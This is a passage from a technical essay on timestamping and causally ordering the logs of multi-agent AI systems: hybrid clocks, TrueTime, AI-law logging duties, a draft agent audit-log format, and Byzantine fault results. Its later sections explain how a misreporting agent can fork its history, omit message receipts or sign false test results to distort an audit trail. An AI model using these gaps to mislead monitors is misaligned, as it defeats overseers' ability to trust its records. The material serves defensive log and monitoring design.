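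Few operators need to meet the light-speed limit, because m can be much longer than the light delay when influence travels by slower routes. If agents can react only by making a new model call, and every call takes at least 200 ms, then m is at least 200 ms for their actions. In that case, clocks synchronised by NTP to within a few milliseconds are accurate enough, even for agents in the same rack. Tool servers and memory stores can react to each other in microseconds, so their events need much more accurate clocks or an explicit record of which component read what.

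## Adding real time for deadlines, silence and outside evidence

Physical clocks also provide information that the happened-before relation does not. C's merge has the vector (1, 2, 2) whether C merged one second or one week after receiving "passed", so the vectors cannot show how long a step took or whether an agent met a deadline. They also cannot place an agent's action before or after an entry in a bank statement, which has a time but no vector.

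The vectors also don't show why an agent is silent. If T sends nothing after t2, its entry in the other agents' vectors stays at 2, whether T has crashed or is running a long test. Lamport wrote that failure "is only meaningful in the context of physical time", because without it there is no way to tell a failed process from one that is pausing between events. Users decide that a system has crashed when they have waited too long for a response.

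### Timeouts

Suppose O sends T a patch, messages take at most three seconds each way, and T always replies within 60 seconds of receiving a patch. If T is working, its reply will reach O within 66 seconds. After a longer silence, O can conclude that T has failed or that one of the limits was wrong.

O needs only its own clock for this, because it is measuring a duration on one machine. A clock that gains or loses 50 parts per million mismeasures a 66-second wait by only 3.3 ms, even if it shows the wrong hour. The software should time the wait with a counter that nobody resets, because an NTP correction during the wait would shorten or lengthen it. Synchronisation matters when one machine sets a deadline such as "approve by 17:00" and another checks it.

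AI agents rarely have a firm limit on how long they take to reply. A model provider may queue a request or refuse it for exceeding a quota, and a hard problem can take far longer than usual. A timeout is therefore only a reason to suspect that an agent has failed. O should log "no reply within 66 seconds", which it observed, rather than "T failed", which is a guess. If O gives the patch to a second tester and T's reply then arrives, the log will still be true, and a reader can see why two agents did the same work.

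### How silence carries information

When message delay has a firm limit, an agent can learn something specific from silence. Ben-Zvi (2011), in *Causality, Knowledge and Coordination in Distributed Systems*, credits Lamport with first exploring this idea beyond ordinary timeouts. Lamport treated an unsent message as a "null message" that arrives when the time limit for a real one runs out.

For example, T could send C "no failure so far" every second until it finds a failure. If the message for 12:00:10 has not arrived by 12:00:13, C can infer that T had found a failure by 12:00:10, although T sent nothing to report it.

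A real tester can also crash, which produces the same silence. This does no harm if C treats silence as a reason not to merge. If T instead sent a message only to object, a crashed tester would appear to approve every patch.

Ben-Zvi adds null messages to the happened-before relation and calls the result syncausality. Syncausality keeps Lamport's rules and adds one more: if process i sends nothing to its neighbour j at time t, then i at time t precedes j at time t + max, where max is the longest a message between them can take. The relation links processes at particular times instead of events, because treating every unsent message as an event would be cumbersome.

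### Coordination without a message chain

*Beyond Lamport's happened-before* (Ben-Zvi and Moses, 2014) proves that processes with known limits on delay can act in a guaranteed order even if no chain of messages runs from one to the next. Ben-Zvi's thesis illustrates this with a suspended bank account.

Charlie's account will stay suspended until he makes a deposit and Bob, at the bank's headquarters, reactivates it. Alice holds a cheque from Charlie and will have to pay a fine if she tries to cash it too early. Messages from Charlie take at most 10 days to reach Bob and at most 12 to reach Alice.

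Charlie makes the deposit on day 0 and immediately writes to Alice and Bob. Bob gets his message on day 2 and reactivates the account at once. Alice gets hers on day 4 and doesn't know whether Bob has received his. But she knows that it must arrive by day 10 and that Bob acts as soon as it does, so she waits until day 10 and safely cashes the cheque without ever hearing from him.

Without time limits, Alice could be certain only if a chain of messages led from Charlie to Bob and then to her. K. Mani Chandy and Jayadev Misra proved the underlying result that a process can learn a new fact about another process only through a chain of messages from it.

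In a variation, Bob's supervisor Susan also hears from Charlie and writes to both Bob and Alice on day 3. Her messages to Bob take at most four days, so he must know about the deposit by day 7. When Susan's message reaches Alice on day 8, Alice can cash the cheque two days earlier than before.

Susan can save another day by using silence as a signal. Suppose she writes to Alice every day until she hears of the deposit, she hears on day 2, and her messages to Alice take at most five days. If no message for day 2 has arrived by day 7, Alice knows that Susan had heard by day 2. Susan passes the news to Bob, who must have it by day 6. Alice can therefore cash the cheque on day 7 without having received a message from anyone about the deposit.

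Ben-Zvi and Moses call the pattern behind all these cases a centipede, and prove that one must exist whenever processes can guarantee to act in a set order after an unpredictable event. With two actions, the pattern needs a third point, which is some process at some time, that satisfies three conditions:

- News of the triggering event has reached that point.
- A message sent from there would be certain to reach the first actor by the time the second one acts.
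- A chain of real or null messages leads from there to the second actor.

In the original story this point is Charlie on day 0, and when Susan writes to Alice it is Susan on day 3.

Alice counted days from Charlie's deposit, but coordination of this kind does not always need a clock. *On Using Time Without Clocks via Zigzag Causality* (2017) describes zigzag causality, in which processes have no clocks or timers and rely only on the events they observe and the limits on message delay. If every message from Charlie took at least 10 days to reach Alice and at most 10 to reach Bob, Alice could cash the cheque as soon as she heard from Charlie.

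An auditor would have trouble checking any of this from the happened-before relation alone. Bob's reactivation and Alice's visit to the bank are concurrent, since no messages connect them. If Alice had gone on day 5, she would also have succeeded, but only by luck, and the message graph would look the same. To tell the two cases apart, an auditor needs the time of Charlie's message, the delay limits and the rule Bob was following. If the message to Bob had taken 11 days, Alice would have followed her rule and still had to pay the fine. A team whose agents coordinate by waiting should therefore log the delay limits they relied on.

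### Hybrid logical clocks

A log used to answer both causal and real-time questions needs timestamps that never put an effect before its cause and that stay close to the time of day. Kulkarni, Demirbas and colleagues designed the hybrid logical clock for this purpose in *Logical Physical Clocks* (2014).

Kulkarni and colleagues timestamp each event with two numbers. The first, l, is the latest physical clock reading that the process has seen, on its own clock or in a message. Readers order events by l and use the second number, a counter c, to break ties. The simplest design would use a single Lamport clock that jumps forward to the physical time whenever it falls behind. They show that this clock can run further and further ahead of real time, because each message in a fast loop adds one to it.

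1. For a local action or the sending of a message, the process sets l to the larger of its old l and its physical clock. If l has not changed, it adds one to c. Otherwise it resets c to zero.
2. On receiving a message, the process sets l to the largest of its old l, the message's l and its physical clock. If the physical clock alone is largest, c becomes zero. Otherwise the process takes the c that came with the largest l, or the larger c if the old l and the message's l are tied, and adds one.

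The merge example illustrates the rules. T's clock is again two seconds ahead of C's, the "passed" message takes half a second to arrive, and the failure report takes three seconds. Clock readings are in seconds after 12:00:00.

| Event | Physical clock of the process | Hybrid clock (l, c) |
|---|---|---|
| t2: T sends "passed" | 10.0 | (10.0, 0) |
| c1: C receives "passed" | 8.5 | (10.0, 1) |
| t3: T finds a failure and sends the report | 10.7 | (10.7, 0) |
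| c2: C merges the patch | 9.7 | (10.0, 2) |
| c3: C receives the failure report | 11.7 | (11.7, 0) |

Sorting by the physical clocks would put C's receipt of "passed" and the merge before T sent the message. The hybrid clock gives the order t2, c1, c2, t3, c3, in which every cause precedes its effects. By the third message, C's physical clock is ahead of every timestamp C has received, so the counter returns to zero.

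The hybrid order still puts the merge before T's discovery of the failure, even though the discovery came a second earlier. The two events are concurrent, so no message corrected T's fast clock. Like a Lamport clock, a hybrid clock cannot show that they are concurrent.

Kulkarni and colleagues prove that if a → b, then a has the lower hybrid timestamp, however wrong the physical clocks are. They also prove that l is never behind the process's own physical clock and never ahead of it by more than the largest difference between any two clocks. If the clocks are worse than the operator thinks, the timestamps still follow the causal order but drift further from real time.

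Safeguards against bad clocks can cause more trouble than the clocks themselves. Kulkarni and colleagues have each process ignore any message whose l is too far ahead of its own clock, record the offending entry and alert an administrator. With a limit of one second, C would have ignored "passed", which was 1.5 seconds ahead. An agent should not lose a safety warning because the sender's clock was fast, so it is better to deliver the message and mark its timestamp as unreliable. If a process's own l is out of bounds, the design resets it to the physical clock, so the next event may get a lower timestamp than the one before.

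The two numbers fit into the 64 bits of an ordinary NTP timestamp, 48 for l and 16 for c. In tests on 16 Amazon servers that sent messages to each other continuously, c never exceeded 7, although l was up to 90.5 ms ahead of a server's own clock. With four servers in Ireland, Tokyo and the eastern and western United States, c was zero about 95% of the time and l was never more than about 0.02 ms ahead. Messages between continents take longer to arrive than the clock error, so their timestamps are already in the past when they arrive. AI agents that take seconds per step should see similarly small values.

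Hybrid clocks also make it easy to find a consistent cut near a given time. An investigator who wants the state of the system at 14:00 takes every event with a hybrid timestamp up to 14:00, and that set includes the cause of every effect in it. The real time of the cut is uncertain by at most the clock error.

### TrueTime and the wait before commit

A hybrid clock does not solve Lamport's telephone problem, because the second request can still get the earlier timestamp if its computer's clock is far enough behind. Google's Spanner database avoids this by waiting.

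*Spanner* (Corbett, Dean and colleagues, 2012) describes a clock service called TrueTime, which answers a request for the time with an interval, from "earliest" to "latest", that must contain the true time. The data centres use both GPS receivers and atomic clocks as references because the two tend to fail for different reasons. Each server checks several references every 30 seconds. Between checks, it assumes its own clock could drift by 200 microseconds per second, so it steadily widens the interval. In 2012, the possible error on either side grew from about 1 ms to 7 ms between checks, then dropped back at the next one.

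Spanner uses the interval to timestamp transactions, which are groups of database changes that take effect together:

1. The server chooses a timestamp no earlier than "latest".
2. It keeps the changes hidden until "earliest" has passed that timestamp.

Suppose the clock error is 4 ms and a server records an approval when its clock puts the current time between 100 and 108 ms. The server assigns the approval a timestamp of 108, then waits about 8 ms, until the earliest possible time is after 108, before making it visible. Any transaction that starts afterwards must get a timestamp later than 108, because the true time has passed 108 and its server's "latest" cannot be behind the true time.

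This guarantee, which Corbett and colleagues call external consistency, covers every pair of transactions in which one commits before the other starts, whether or not a message or phone call connects them. The log of committed transactions therefore shows real-time precedence, which a monitor that only writes entries around operations cannot always establish. Spanner can provide this guarantee because it controls when a transaction finishes.

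The guarantee fails if a server's clock is off by more than its stated error. Suppose the approval becomes visible at 112 ms and an agent starts the deletion at 113 ms on a different group of servers. If the clock there is 20 ms slow but its stated error is still 4 ms, its interval will be 89 to 97 ms. The deletion may then get the timestamp 97, which is 11 ms before the approval's. An auditor who reads the database as it stood at 100 ms would find the deletion without the approval, and no sign that anything was wrong.

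Overstating the clock error only makes Spanner slower. Corbett and colleagues report that the error rose for about an hour when engineers shut down two reference clocks for maintenance, which would have lengthened waits. Understating the error is more dangerous, but they consider it very rare because Google's records showed that faulty processors were six times as common as faulty clocks. Google also removes machines whose clocks drift too fast. An operator without this equipment and monitoring has less reason to trust its stated error.

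Kulkarni and colleagues object that Spanner's method needs special hardware and that waiting reduces how much the database can do at once. These drawbacks matter less for agents. A team with ordinary NTP clocks and a reliable error limit of 50 ms would wait about 100 ms, which is little time for an agent that takes seconds over each step. Hybrid clocks are enough for most of the log, and the team can reserve the wait for approvals and other records whose real-time order it may have to prove.

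### Logs from separate organisations

The blackout of 14 August 2003 cut off power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official inquiry, by the US-Canada Power System Outage Task Force, which published its final report in 2004, had many timestamped records, but different sources stamped them in different ways, and not all the clocks followed the US national time standard. Working out when events had occurred was a large and sometimes difficult task. The task force concluded that synchronised recorders would have made it much faster and easier, and recommended requiring them.

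Causal links in the logs could not have replaced those clocks. When a power line fails, its load shifts to other lines through the grid itself, which carries no message identifiers. The records of separate companies could be put in a common order only by real time. That order was not sufficient to establish causes, though. The timeline that the task force issued a month after the blackout listed the main events in sequence but did not try to explain which had caused which.

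Financial regulators already set limits on clock error. Rules the EU adopted in 2016 allowed high-frequency traders' clocks to differ from Coordinated Universal Time by at most 100 microseconds. The limit was one millisecond for most other electronic trading and one second for voice trading. In the United States, the brokers' regulator FINRA has allowed 50 milliseconds for electronic orders and one second for manual ones. These limits apply to each clock, so two compliant clocks can differ from each other by up to twice the limit.

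The trading rules match the accuracy of the clock to the speed of the activity, which is a sensible approach for agents too.

### What AI laws require

*Article 12* of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and major modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article requires "a level of traceability" appropriate to the system's purpose, but it sets no standard for clock accuracy and does not mention causal links. It specifically requires times only for remote biometric identification systems, whose logs must show when each use started and ended.

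These obligations do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them. According to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include some in border control and law enforcement. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI built into products that other EU laws regulate.

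New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, gives large AI developers 72 hours to report a serious incident. California's SB 53, already in force, gives them 15 days. Both deadlines depend on when the developer learns of the incident, which may be long after it occurs.

A clock error of a few seconds makes little difference to a 72-hour deadline. It matters more that the log shows when evidence of the incident reached someone at the company. If a monitor flags an agent's action on Friday and nobody opens the alert until Monday, the developer needs separate records of when the agent acted, when the monitor raised the alert and when someone opened it. Whether the 72 hours started on Friday or Monday is a legal question that timestamps alone cannot settle.

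### A draft standard for agent logs

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format in a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The August version is a work in progress and expires in February 2027. It wrongly says that Article 12 requires logs to conform to recognised standards, and it still gives August 2026 as the date for high-risk systems.

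The format records both time and causal links. Every entry needs a timestamp, preferably to the millisecond, and the identifier of the previous entry in the same session. A tool's response must include a reference to the call that produced it. If an agent splits into parallel paths, each path gets its own session, and the parent's log must include a reference to that session. Each entry also includes a hash of the previous one, to reveal tampering.

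The format has an entry type for delegating a task, but none for receiving a message from another agent. It could record that O delegated testing to T, but it has no standard field for linking the "passed" message C received to the one T sent. Sharif recommends using the timestamps on delegation entries to line up different agents' logs. A team that adopts the format should also record message identifiers at both sending and receipt, which the draft's rules on extra fields allow.

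Sharif requires agents to synchronise their clocks by NTP or PTP and to raise an alert if drift exceeds 100 ms. Two clocks within that limit could be up to 200 ms apart, about as long as a fast model call. That leaves no margin under Lamport's inequality for detecting influence outside the log.

The draft also requires that timestamps within a session never decrease. If NTP sets an agent's clock back, an untampered log could fail this check. A hybrid timestamp in an additional field would preserve the order, but the required timestamp would still need a clock that the software corrects by slowing it down instead of setting it back.

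For high-risk systems, an agent must write one entry before any action that changes something outside it and another afterwards. These entries bracket the action, so a monitor can use them to prove that one operation finished before another began, provided the agent waits for the first entry to be stored. The labels saying whether an entry was written before or after the action can easily be wrong. The draft's own example marks the entry for a sanctions check as written before the check ran, but the entry includes the check's duration, 145 ms, which nobody could have known until the check ended.

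## Keeping the order trustworthy when an agent misreports

Vector clocks give the right order only if every process reports correctly. Each process has to count its own events, attach its list of counts to every message it sends, and merge the lists it receives. An agent may fail to do this because of a bug or because someone has taken control of it.

A Byzantine process may depart from its protocol in any way, including by reporting false events. The term covers accidents as well as deception, since other processes often cannot tell them apart. A correct process follows the protocol exactly. The usual model assumes that a Byzantine process cannot impersonate another process or create new ones. An operator whose agents can start sub-agents has to enforce these limits by issuing every identity itself.

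### Two messages with the same vector

*Byzantine Eventual Consistency and the Fundamental Limits of Peer-to-Peer Databases* (Kleppmann and Howard, 2020) describes three processes, p, q and r, that keep copies of the same data. Process q is faulty. It creates two different messages, A and B, gives both the vector (0, 1, 0), and sends A to p and B to r. When p and r later compare vectors, they find them equal and conclude that they hold the same history, even though p has never seen B and r has never seen A.

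The same could happen in the merge example. If T sent "passed" to C and "failed" to O, and counted each as its second event, both messages would carry (1, 2, 0). An investigator who saw that O and C had both heard of T's second event would assume T had told them the same thing.

A count doesn't identify a message's content, so Kleppmann and Howard replace the vector with hashes. Each message includes the hashes of its immediate predecessors, which are the latest messages its sender holds. It also includes a digital signature, which only the sender's private key can produce but anyone can check. When p and r compare the hashes of their latest messages, the hashes differ, so each requests the messages it lacks and both end up with A and B.

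Kleppmann and Howard prove that this works with any number of Byzantine processes, as long as the correct ones can reach each other without going through faulty ones. The correct processes get the same set of messages, but they cannot tell from those messages whether A or B was true.

### Which errors remain

Besides a shared set of messages, a monitor needs to know whether one event really happened before another. Misra and Kshemkalyani (2025), in *Byzantine-tolerant detection of causality*, compare the real history of a run with the history that an algorithm collects from the processes' reports. A false link is a pair a → b that appears only in the collected history, and a missed link is one that appears only in the real history.

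They prove that one Byzantine process is enough to make error-free detection impossible in an asynchronous system, where messages can take arbitrarily long. The proof does not depend on the type of clock, so no improvement to vector clocks can get round it. The errors that remain depend on how the processes communicate:

| Type of message | Without cryptography | With cryptography |
|---|---|---|
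| One-to-one | False links and missed links | Missed links only |
| To a group | False links and missed links | Missed links only |
| Broadcast to everyone | Missed links only | Missed links only |

The "missed links only" entries assume that fewer than a third of the processes are Byzantine.

Broadcasting prevents false links because every correct process eventually receives every message and can check that the message behind a link exists before accepting the link. Outsiders cannot check a private message this way. The sender can instead broadcast an encrypted copy, so that everyone can confirm the message exists but only its recipients can read it. Outsiders still cannot tell whether the encrypted text meant anything, so a link in the log may rest on a message of random characters.

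Missed links are harder to prevent. Suppose a chain of messages runs from O through T to C. The chain exists only if T received O's message before sending its own, and only T observes both events. If T's report omits the receipt or places it after the send, the chain disappears from the collected history.

Even identifying the faulty process would not solve the problem. If C knows that T is Byzantine and sees no link through T, C still cannot tell whether the link never existed or T failed to report it. Misra and Kshemkalyani conclude that detecting causality is harder than reaching agreement, which no protocol can guarantee in an asynchronous system with one faulty process. If processes can crash but never misreport, detection remains possible, because the messages a process sent before crashing carried its history.

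The table covers only the sending and receipt of messages. For local actions, every method still allows both kinds of error, because there may be no event elsewhere to confirm what the process reports.

These results mean that a missing link in a log rules out influence through recorded messages only if all reports are true. If an agent may have misreported, an investigator can't use a missing link to clear anyone. A link that other processes have confirmed is better evidence. In the merge example, the failure report and the merge are concurrent because the log places the report's arrival after the merge. If C wrote that entry, it is only C's account of when C learned of the failure.

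### Chains through correct processes

Misra and Kshemkalyani also define a weaker relation, "Byzantine happened before", which requires a chain from a to b that passes only through correct processes. Algorithms can detect this relation without either kind of error for one-to-one and broadcast messages, even without cryptography. Group messages need cryptography to guarantee that all correct members receive the same message.

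In the proof for one-to-one messages, a process follows each message it sends with a notice to every other process. The notice identifies that send event and the process's own events since its last notice. Each process is responsible for its own part of the history, so a Byzantine process can corrupt its own part but cannot add to or delete from a correct process's part. If every process on a chain is correct, all of the chain's links eventually reach the reader. Such a chain from a to b means that a happened before b, so a false link is impossible by definition.

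Misra and Kshemkalyani call this result "of questionable practical use", because a reader who doesn't know which processes are correct cannot tell whether a chain of correct processes exists. The result is more useful to a designer, who can decide in advance which components to trust and send important messages through them. If O also notifies C of the patch directly, the link from O to C no longer depends on T's report.

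### What a known time limit restores

Part of the difficulty in an asynchronous system is that a process never knows when to stop waiting. Suppose T's log mentions a message from O, and C asks O to confirm it. If no answer has come, the confirmation may be late, or O may never have sent one. C could record a false link by accepting the entry or miss a real one by rejecting it. With a known limit on message delay, C can decide once the limit passes, much as Alice could act on silence in the bank example.

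Misra and Kshemkalyani (2024), in *Detecting causality in the presence of Byzantine processes*, prove that error-free detection of causality is possible when message delays and the relative speeds of processes have known bounds. The bounds alone are not enough, and the paper gives two methods that use them.

The first method replaces each process with 3t + 1 copies, of which up to t may be Byzantine. A recipient accepts a message only after t + 1 of the sender's copies have sent the same message, so at least one correct copy must have sent it. With t = 1, three agents become 12 copies, and one message between two agents becomes 16 messages between copies, plus those the copies need to stay consistent with each other. This method also works if the bounds hold only some of the time.

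Correct copies must produce the same output from the same inputs. A language model may answer the same prompt differently, so this method suits a message queue or a tool server better than an agent.

The second method needs no copies. The processes work in rounds and encrypt every message they broadcast. No process can read a message until enough processes have released their decryption shares, so every process records the message before any can act on its content. Tolerating f Byzantine processes takes f + 2 rounds and at least f + 2 processes. With three agents, one of them possibly Byzantine, and a three-second limit on delay, each message would take about nine seconds.

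This method covers only sendings and receipts, and assumes that processes never communicate outside the protocol. If they do, missed links return.

A time bound restores some of what causal order loses when reports may be false. But the bound must actually hold, and an operator can guarantee that more easily for queues and log servers than for AI agents.

### Snapshots and other tasks

*Impossibility Results for Byzantine-Tolerant State Observation, Synchronization, and Graph Computation Problems* (Kshemkalyani and Misra, 2025) extends the impossibility result to ten standard tasks, including taking a snapshot, detecting a deadlock and establishing that all work has finished. Each task requires a process to determine that an event has happened inside another process, and processes outside it may be unable to confirm such an event.

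A false link can produce an incomplete or inconsistent snapshot, or cause the system to declare that all agents have finished while one is still working. A missed link can prevent the snapshot from ever completing. With a lock that should admit one process at a time, a false link can let in two, and a missed link can keep every process out.

A snapshot that relies on an agent to record its own state is therefore weak evidence about that agent. The theorem applies to distributed algorithms in which no process can see another's variables, and Kshemkalyani and Misra recommend other approaches where processes may be Byzantine. Operators often have such an approach available, because the platform that runs an agent can copy its context or check whether it is still running without asking the agent.

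### What signatures and hashes add

In Sharif's draft log format, each entry includes a hash of the previous one. Together with signatures, these hashes commit each agent to what it has claimed. Once T has signed "passed" and C has a copy, T cannot change the text or plausibly deny having sent it. If the signed message includes the hash of the patch, T cannot later claim to have tested a different version.

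Signatures can also expose a fork, in which a process gives different histories to different readers. Under Kleppmann and Howard's rules, a correct process's previous message is always in the past of its next one, so its messages form a single chain. If O and C find two messages signed by T, and neither is in the other's past, the signatures prove that T broke the rules.

O and C can discover the fork only by comparing what they hold. Log collectors should therefore regularly exchange the hash of the latest entry they have from each process. If two hashes differ, the collectors can check whether one history continues the other. The hashes are short and do not reveal the text of the entries.

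Hashes and signatures cannot recover an event that nobody reported. Misra and Kshemkalyani examine logs in which each hash covers the whole history before it, and find that the hashes are valid for whatever history a process reports, including invented events. If most processes are correct, comparing their accounts can remove false happened-before links, but missed links remain.

An unbroken chain of hashes shows that nobody has altered the entries since their author committed to them, provided that someone else holds a later hash to check against. The entries may still be incomplete or false. T's signature on "passed" proves that T sent the message, but T may never have run the tests.

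### Clocks that carry a proof

Hashes reveal later changes to a log's entries, but a process can still calculate its clock wrongly. *Building a Verifiable Logical Clock for P2P Networks* (Sun, Tao and colleagues, 2024) presents Chrono, a system designed to prevent this. Its clock resembles a vector clock, but each value comes with a proof that the process followed the update rules, had permission to increase the counter, and used only valid clocks as inputs. An optional check stops a process from returning to an older value of its own clock, which would make two of its own events look concurrent.

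The proofs can come from a group of servers that sign valid updates, from trusted hardware that runs a program in a protected environment and certifies which program it is, or from a cryptographic proof system that needs no outside server. With four servers, one of which may be Byzantine, an ordinary update needs two signatures so that at least one comes from an honest server. The optional check needs three, because any two groups of three share an honest server that has stored the latest value.

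Servers and trusted hardware produced proofs in milliseconds, while cryptographic proofs took more than a second. In a test with a lock service, Chrono added less than 1% to latency in one configuration and 38% in another. Putting every request in a total order raised latency to 4.3 times the unprotected level. Any of these proofs would be fast enough for most agents that take seconds per step.

Sun and colleagues' definitions don't seem to support their claim that their clock has the same causal guarantees as earlier clocks even when some processes are Byzantine. An update may have no incoming clocks, because that is how a process records a local event. The proof therefore shows that T correctly combined the clocks it declared, but not that it declared every message it had read.

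Chrono also allows application-specific checks, which could narrow this gap. For example, an operator could reject any merge whose inputs omit the clock of a test result. C would then have to declare the approval it relied on, but could still leave out a failure report it had also read.

### Order based on what others observed

In *Byzantine Reliable Broadcast with Causal Ordering*, Barbaraci and Cachin (2026) base the order of messages on what a sufficiently large group of correct processes has observed. They argue that a process's own account of what its message depends on is not enough, because no single observer can tell a false account from a true one.

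Each message first circulates as a label, with its content hidden. A process acknowledges a label when it first sees it, and schedules the label after enough processes have confirmed that the label exists. There are n processes, of which at most f may be Byzantine, and f must be less than n/3. When labels 1 and 2 come from different senders, label 1 comes first if more than (n − f)/2 correct processes had scheduled it before any correct process acknowledged label 2.

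If the sender is correct, the content stays hidden until that many correct processes have scheduled its label. Any message that draws on the content must therefore come later, and every correct process will deliver the two messages in that order, whatever the second sender declares.

Suppose one of four processes is Byzantine. For label 1 to come first, at least two of the three correct processes must have scheduled it before any of them acknowledged label 2. Label 2 can then advance only with confirmations from three processes, at least two of them correct. Any two pairs chosen from the three correct processes overlap, so at least one of those confirmations will list label 1 as already scheduled. Other correct processes will wait until they have scheduled label 1 too.

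With this protection, label 2 may come after label 1 even if the sender of message 2 never read message 1. This is harmless for delivering messages, but an investigator should not use the order to show what an agent knew. The protocol also sends every message to every process and takes five rounds of communication, so it suits shared announcements better than private exchanges.

Barbaraci and Cachin's protocol, like copies or signing servers, fails if too many participants are Byzantine. Agents built on the same model may make the same mistake at the same time, so the failures of four such agents are not independent. Ordinary software on separately managed machines is a better choice of participant.

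### Who should write the log

Misra and Kshemkalyani consider using trusted components to get around their impossibility results. They object that if a component beyond Byzantine influence checks every event, the system is no longer the one the theorem covers, because it relies on a reliable central authority. The objection is fair in theory, but operators of agent systems often already run such components, including message queues and tool servers.

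It is therefore best for tools and message carriers outside the agents' control to write the log entries. Missed links arise because only the agent knows whether it received one message before sending another. If separate software supplies the model's input, collects its output and logs both, the order no longer depends on the agent's report. The model may still behave badly, but the process that keeps the counters is correct. If every recorded chain passes only through such processes, Misra and Kshemkalyani's weaker relation covers every chain.

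| Event | Who should write the entry |
|---|---|
| A message enters a model's input | The software that assembles the input |
| An agent sends a message | The queue or gateway that carries it |
| A tool changes a file or database | The tool server |
| A user approves an action | The approval page |
| An agent gives its reasons | The agent, with the entry marked as its own claim |

An agent's local actions need the most care. If T runs tests in its own workspace, the only evidence in the log that they passed is T's own report. If T has to ask a separate test server to run them, the request and result become messages, and the server's own log entry can confirm the result. The server can also send the result directly to C, so C doesn't have to trust T's summary.

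The logging software should run under an account that the agents cannot use, with signing keys that they cannot read. This software can also fail, so where possible two components should log each message, such as the queue that carries it and the server that receives it. If one loses or corrupts an entry, the two records will differ. For the most important records, an operator could run four copies of the log server to tolerate one Byzantine copy.

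An operator cannot put its own logging software inside another company's agents, but it can log every message it exchanges with them. It can also require the other company to sign its messages and include the hashes of their predecessors. The other company then can't change its claims later without being detected, but the operator still can't confirm what happened inside that company's agents.

The rule also doesn't address hidden channels, because carriers can log only what passes through them. An operator should therefore limit agents' network and file access to routes that a carrier logs, as far as the agents' work allows.

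## Deciding when an agent may act on what it has heard

A trustworthy log shows afterwards what an agent could have known when it acted. Rules for when an agent may act must use the same information during the run. When C decides whether to merge the patch, its decision can depend only on its causal past.

*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) builds its theory of coordination on this limit. *Causality and Epistemic Reasoning in Byzantine Multi-Agent Systems* (Kuznets, Prosperi and colleagues, 2019) cites a related principle of Moses's, that an agent must know a condition holds before taking an action that requires it. For C, the condition might be that no test has failed.

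### What C can know about T

Chandy and Misra, in *How Processes Learn* (1985), define knowledge by comparing runs. Two runs look the same to a process if its own sequence of events is identical in both. The process knows a fact if the fact is true in every possible run that looks the same to it. This definition sets the upper limit on what any program could conclude from the same events, regardless of what a language model has actually worked out.

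In a second run of the merge example, T's further test succeeds and T sends nothing more. Up to the merge, C's events are the same in both runs, so C cannot determine at c2 whether the failure has occurred. Any rule that stops C from merging the faulty patch would also stop it from merging the good one. A language model's choices can vary by chance, but they cannot depend on a failure that C has not heard about.

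This definition leads to the result behind the bank example. If message delays have no firm limit, C can learn something new about T only through a chain of messages from T. Kuznets and colleagues show that when agents may misreport, each agent in the chain must also have still been behaving correctly when it sent its message.

Chandy and Misra proved, in their theorem about losing knowledge, that if C knows T is in some state and T later leaves that state, a chain of messages must have run from C to T in between. If T could have changed without hearing from C, C's events would have been the same either way, so C could not have known T's state.

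C can therefore know that T had found no failure when T sent "passed", because nothing can make that false later. C can know that T has still found no failure only if T cannot find one before hearing from C. T could ensure this by suspending its tests until C replied, but that would not improve the patch. The theorem is more helpful for things that T controls. If T promises not to edit the patch until C releases it, C can know that the patch has not changed.

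### Why agents cannot be certain of acting together

Some plans need two agents to act at the same moment, for instance to shut down an old database just as a new one takes over. Halpern and Moses study this problem through a puzzle about two generals. The generals will win if they attack together, but either would lose alone, and they can communicate only by a messenger whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn but will not attack without an acknowledgement. General B sends one but cannot tell whether it arrived, so B needs an acknowledgement too, and so on.

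No number of messages is enough. Suppose a plan worked after a certain number of deliveries. The sender of the last message cannot tell whether it arrived, and so must attack either way. Because the generals always attack together, the recipient must also attack either way, so the plan would work without that message. Repeating the argument removes every message, leaving B to attack without having heard of any plan.

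The generals lack common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Halpern and Moses prove that a guaranteed simultaneous attack requires common knowledge of the attack, and each delivered message adds at most one level of this knowledge. They also prove that messages cannot create common knowledge if some may never arrive, or if all arrive but with no limit on the delay.

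Even a firm limit on delivery time does not by itself give agents common knowledge. If a message takes either no time or three seconds, each further level of "T knows that C knows" takes another three seconds to establish, and there are infinitely many levels. If the agents shared a perfect clock and everyone knew the limit, a message stamped 12:00:00 would become common knowledge at 12:00:03. Real clocks always differ slightly, so Halpern and Moses conclude that, strictly speaking, agents in practical systems cannot gain common knowledge.

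They also show that most coordination needs less. If all agents receive a broadcast within half a second of each other, they can guarantee to act within half a second of each other. Requiring an order instead of simultaneity is often simpler still. The new database can start first and send a message, and the old one can shut down when the message arrives. If the message never arrives, two databases are running instead of none.

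### A merge rule based on the causal past

Bollig's Causal Past Logic is a language for writing conditions that an agent can check from its causal past. Such a condition is called a guard when it decides which branch of a workflow an agent takes. The logic has two main operators:

- **@T** refers to the latest event of T in the causal past of the current event. @T.x is the value that the variable x had there, and @T(p) means that the condition p held there.
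- **p since q** means that q held at some event of a process, and p has held at every later event of that process up to the present one.

Without its security check, Bollig's merge guard has two parts, and C may merge only if both hold:

1. @T.candidate = candidate
2. @T((status ≠ failed and status ≠ pending) since status = passed)

The first part requires T's latest visible event to concern the patch that C is about to merge. Otherwise, C could merge version 2 on the basis of a test of version 1. The second part requires T to have passed the patch and recorded no failure since. T's status returns to "pending" when it starts on another patch, so an old pass cannot carry over. If T continues testing the same patch, with the status "checking", the pass remains valid.

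A guard must also be safe when C has heard nothing from T. In Bollig's logic, any comparison that uses T's variables is then false, so this guard blocks the merge. The guard "not (@T.status = failed)" would allow the merge, because the comparison is false and its negation is true. Requiring a reported pass is therefore safer than requiring only that no failure has been reported.

### How each agent's view stays current

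The software around each agent keeps a vector clock and a row of data for every agent it has heard of. C's row for T contains the truth value of each part of the guard at T's latest visible event, along with T's candidate. Every message carries the sender's clock and rows. When a message arrives, the receiving software does the following:

1. It compares the message's count for each agent with its own. Where the message's count is larger, it copies the message's row for that agent over its own.
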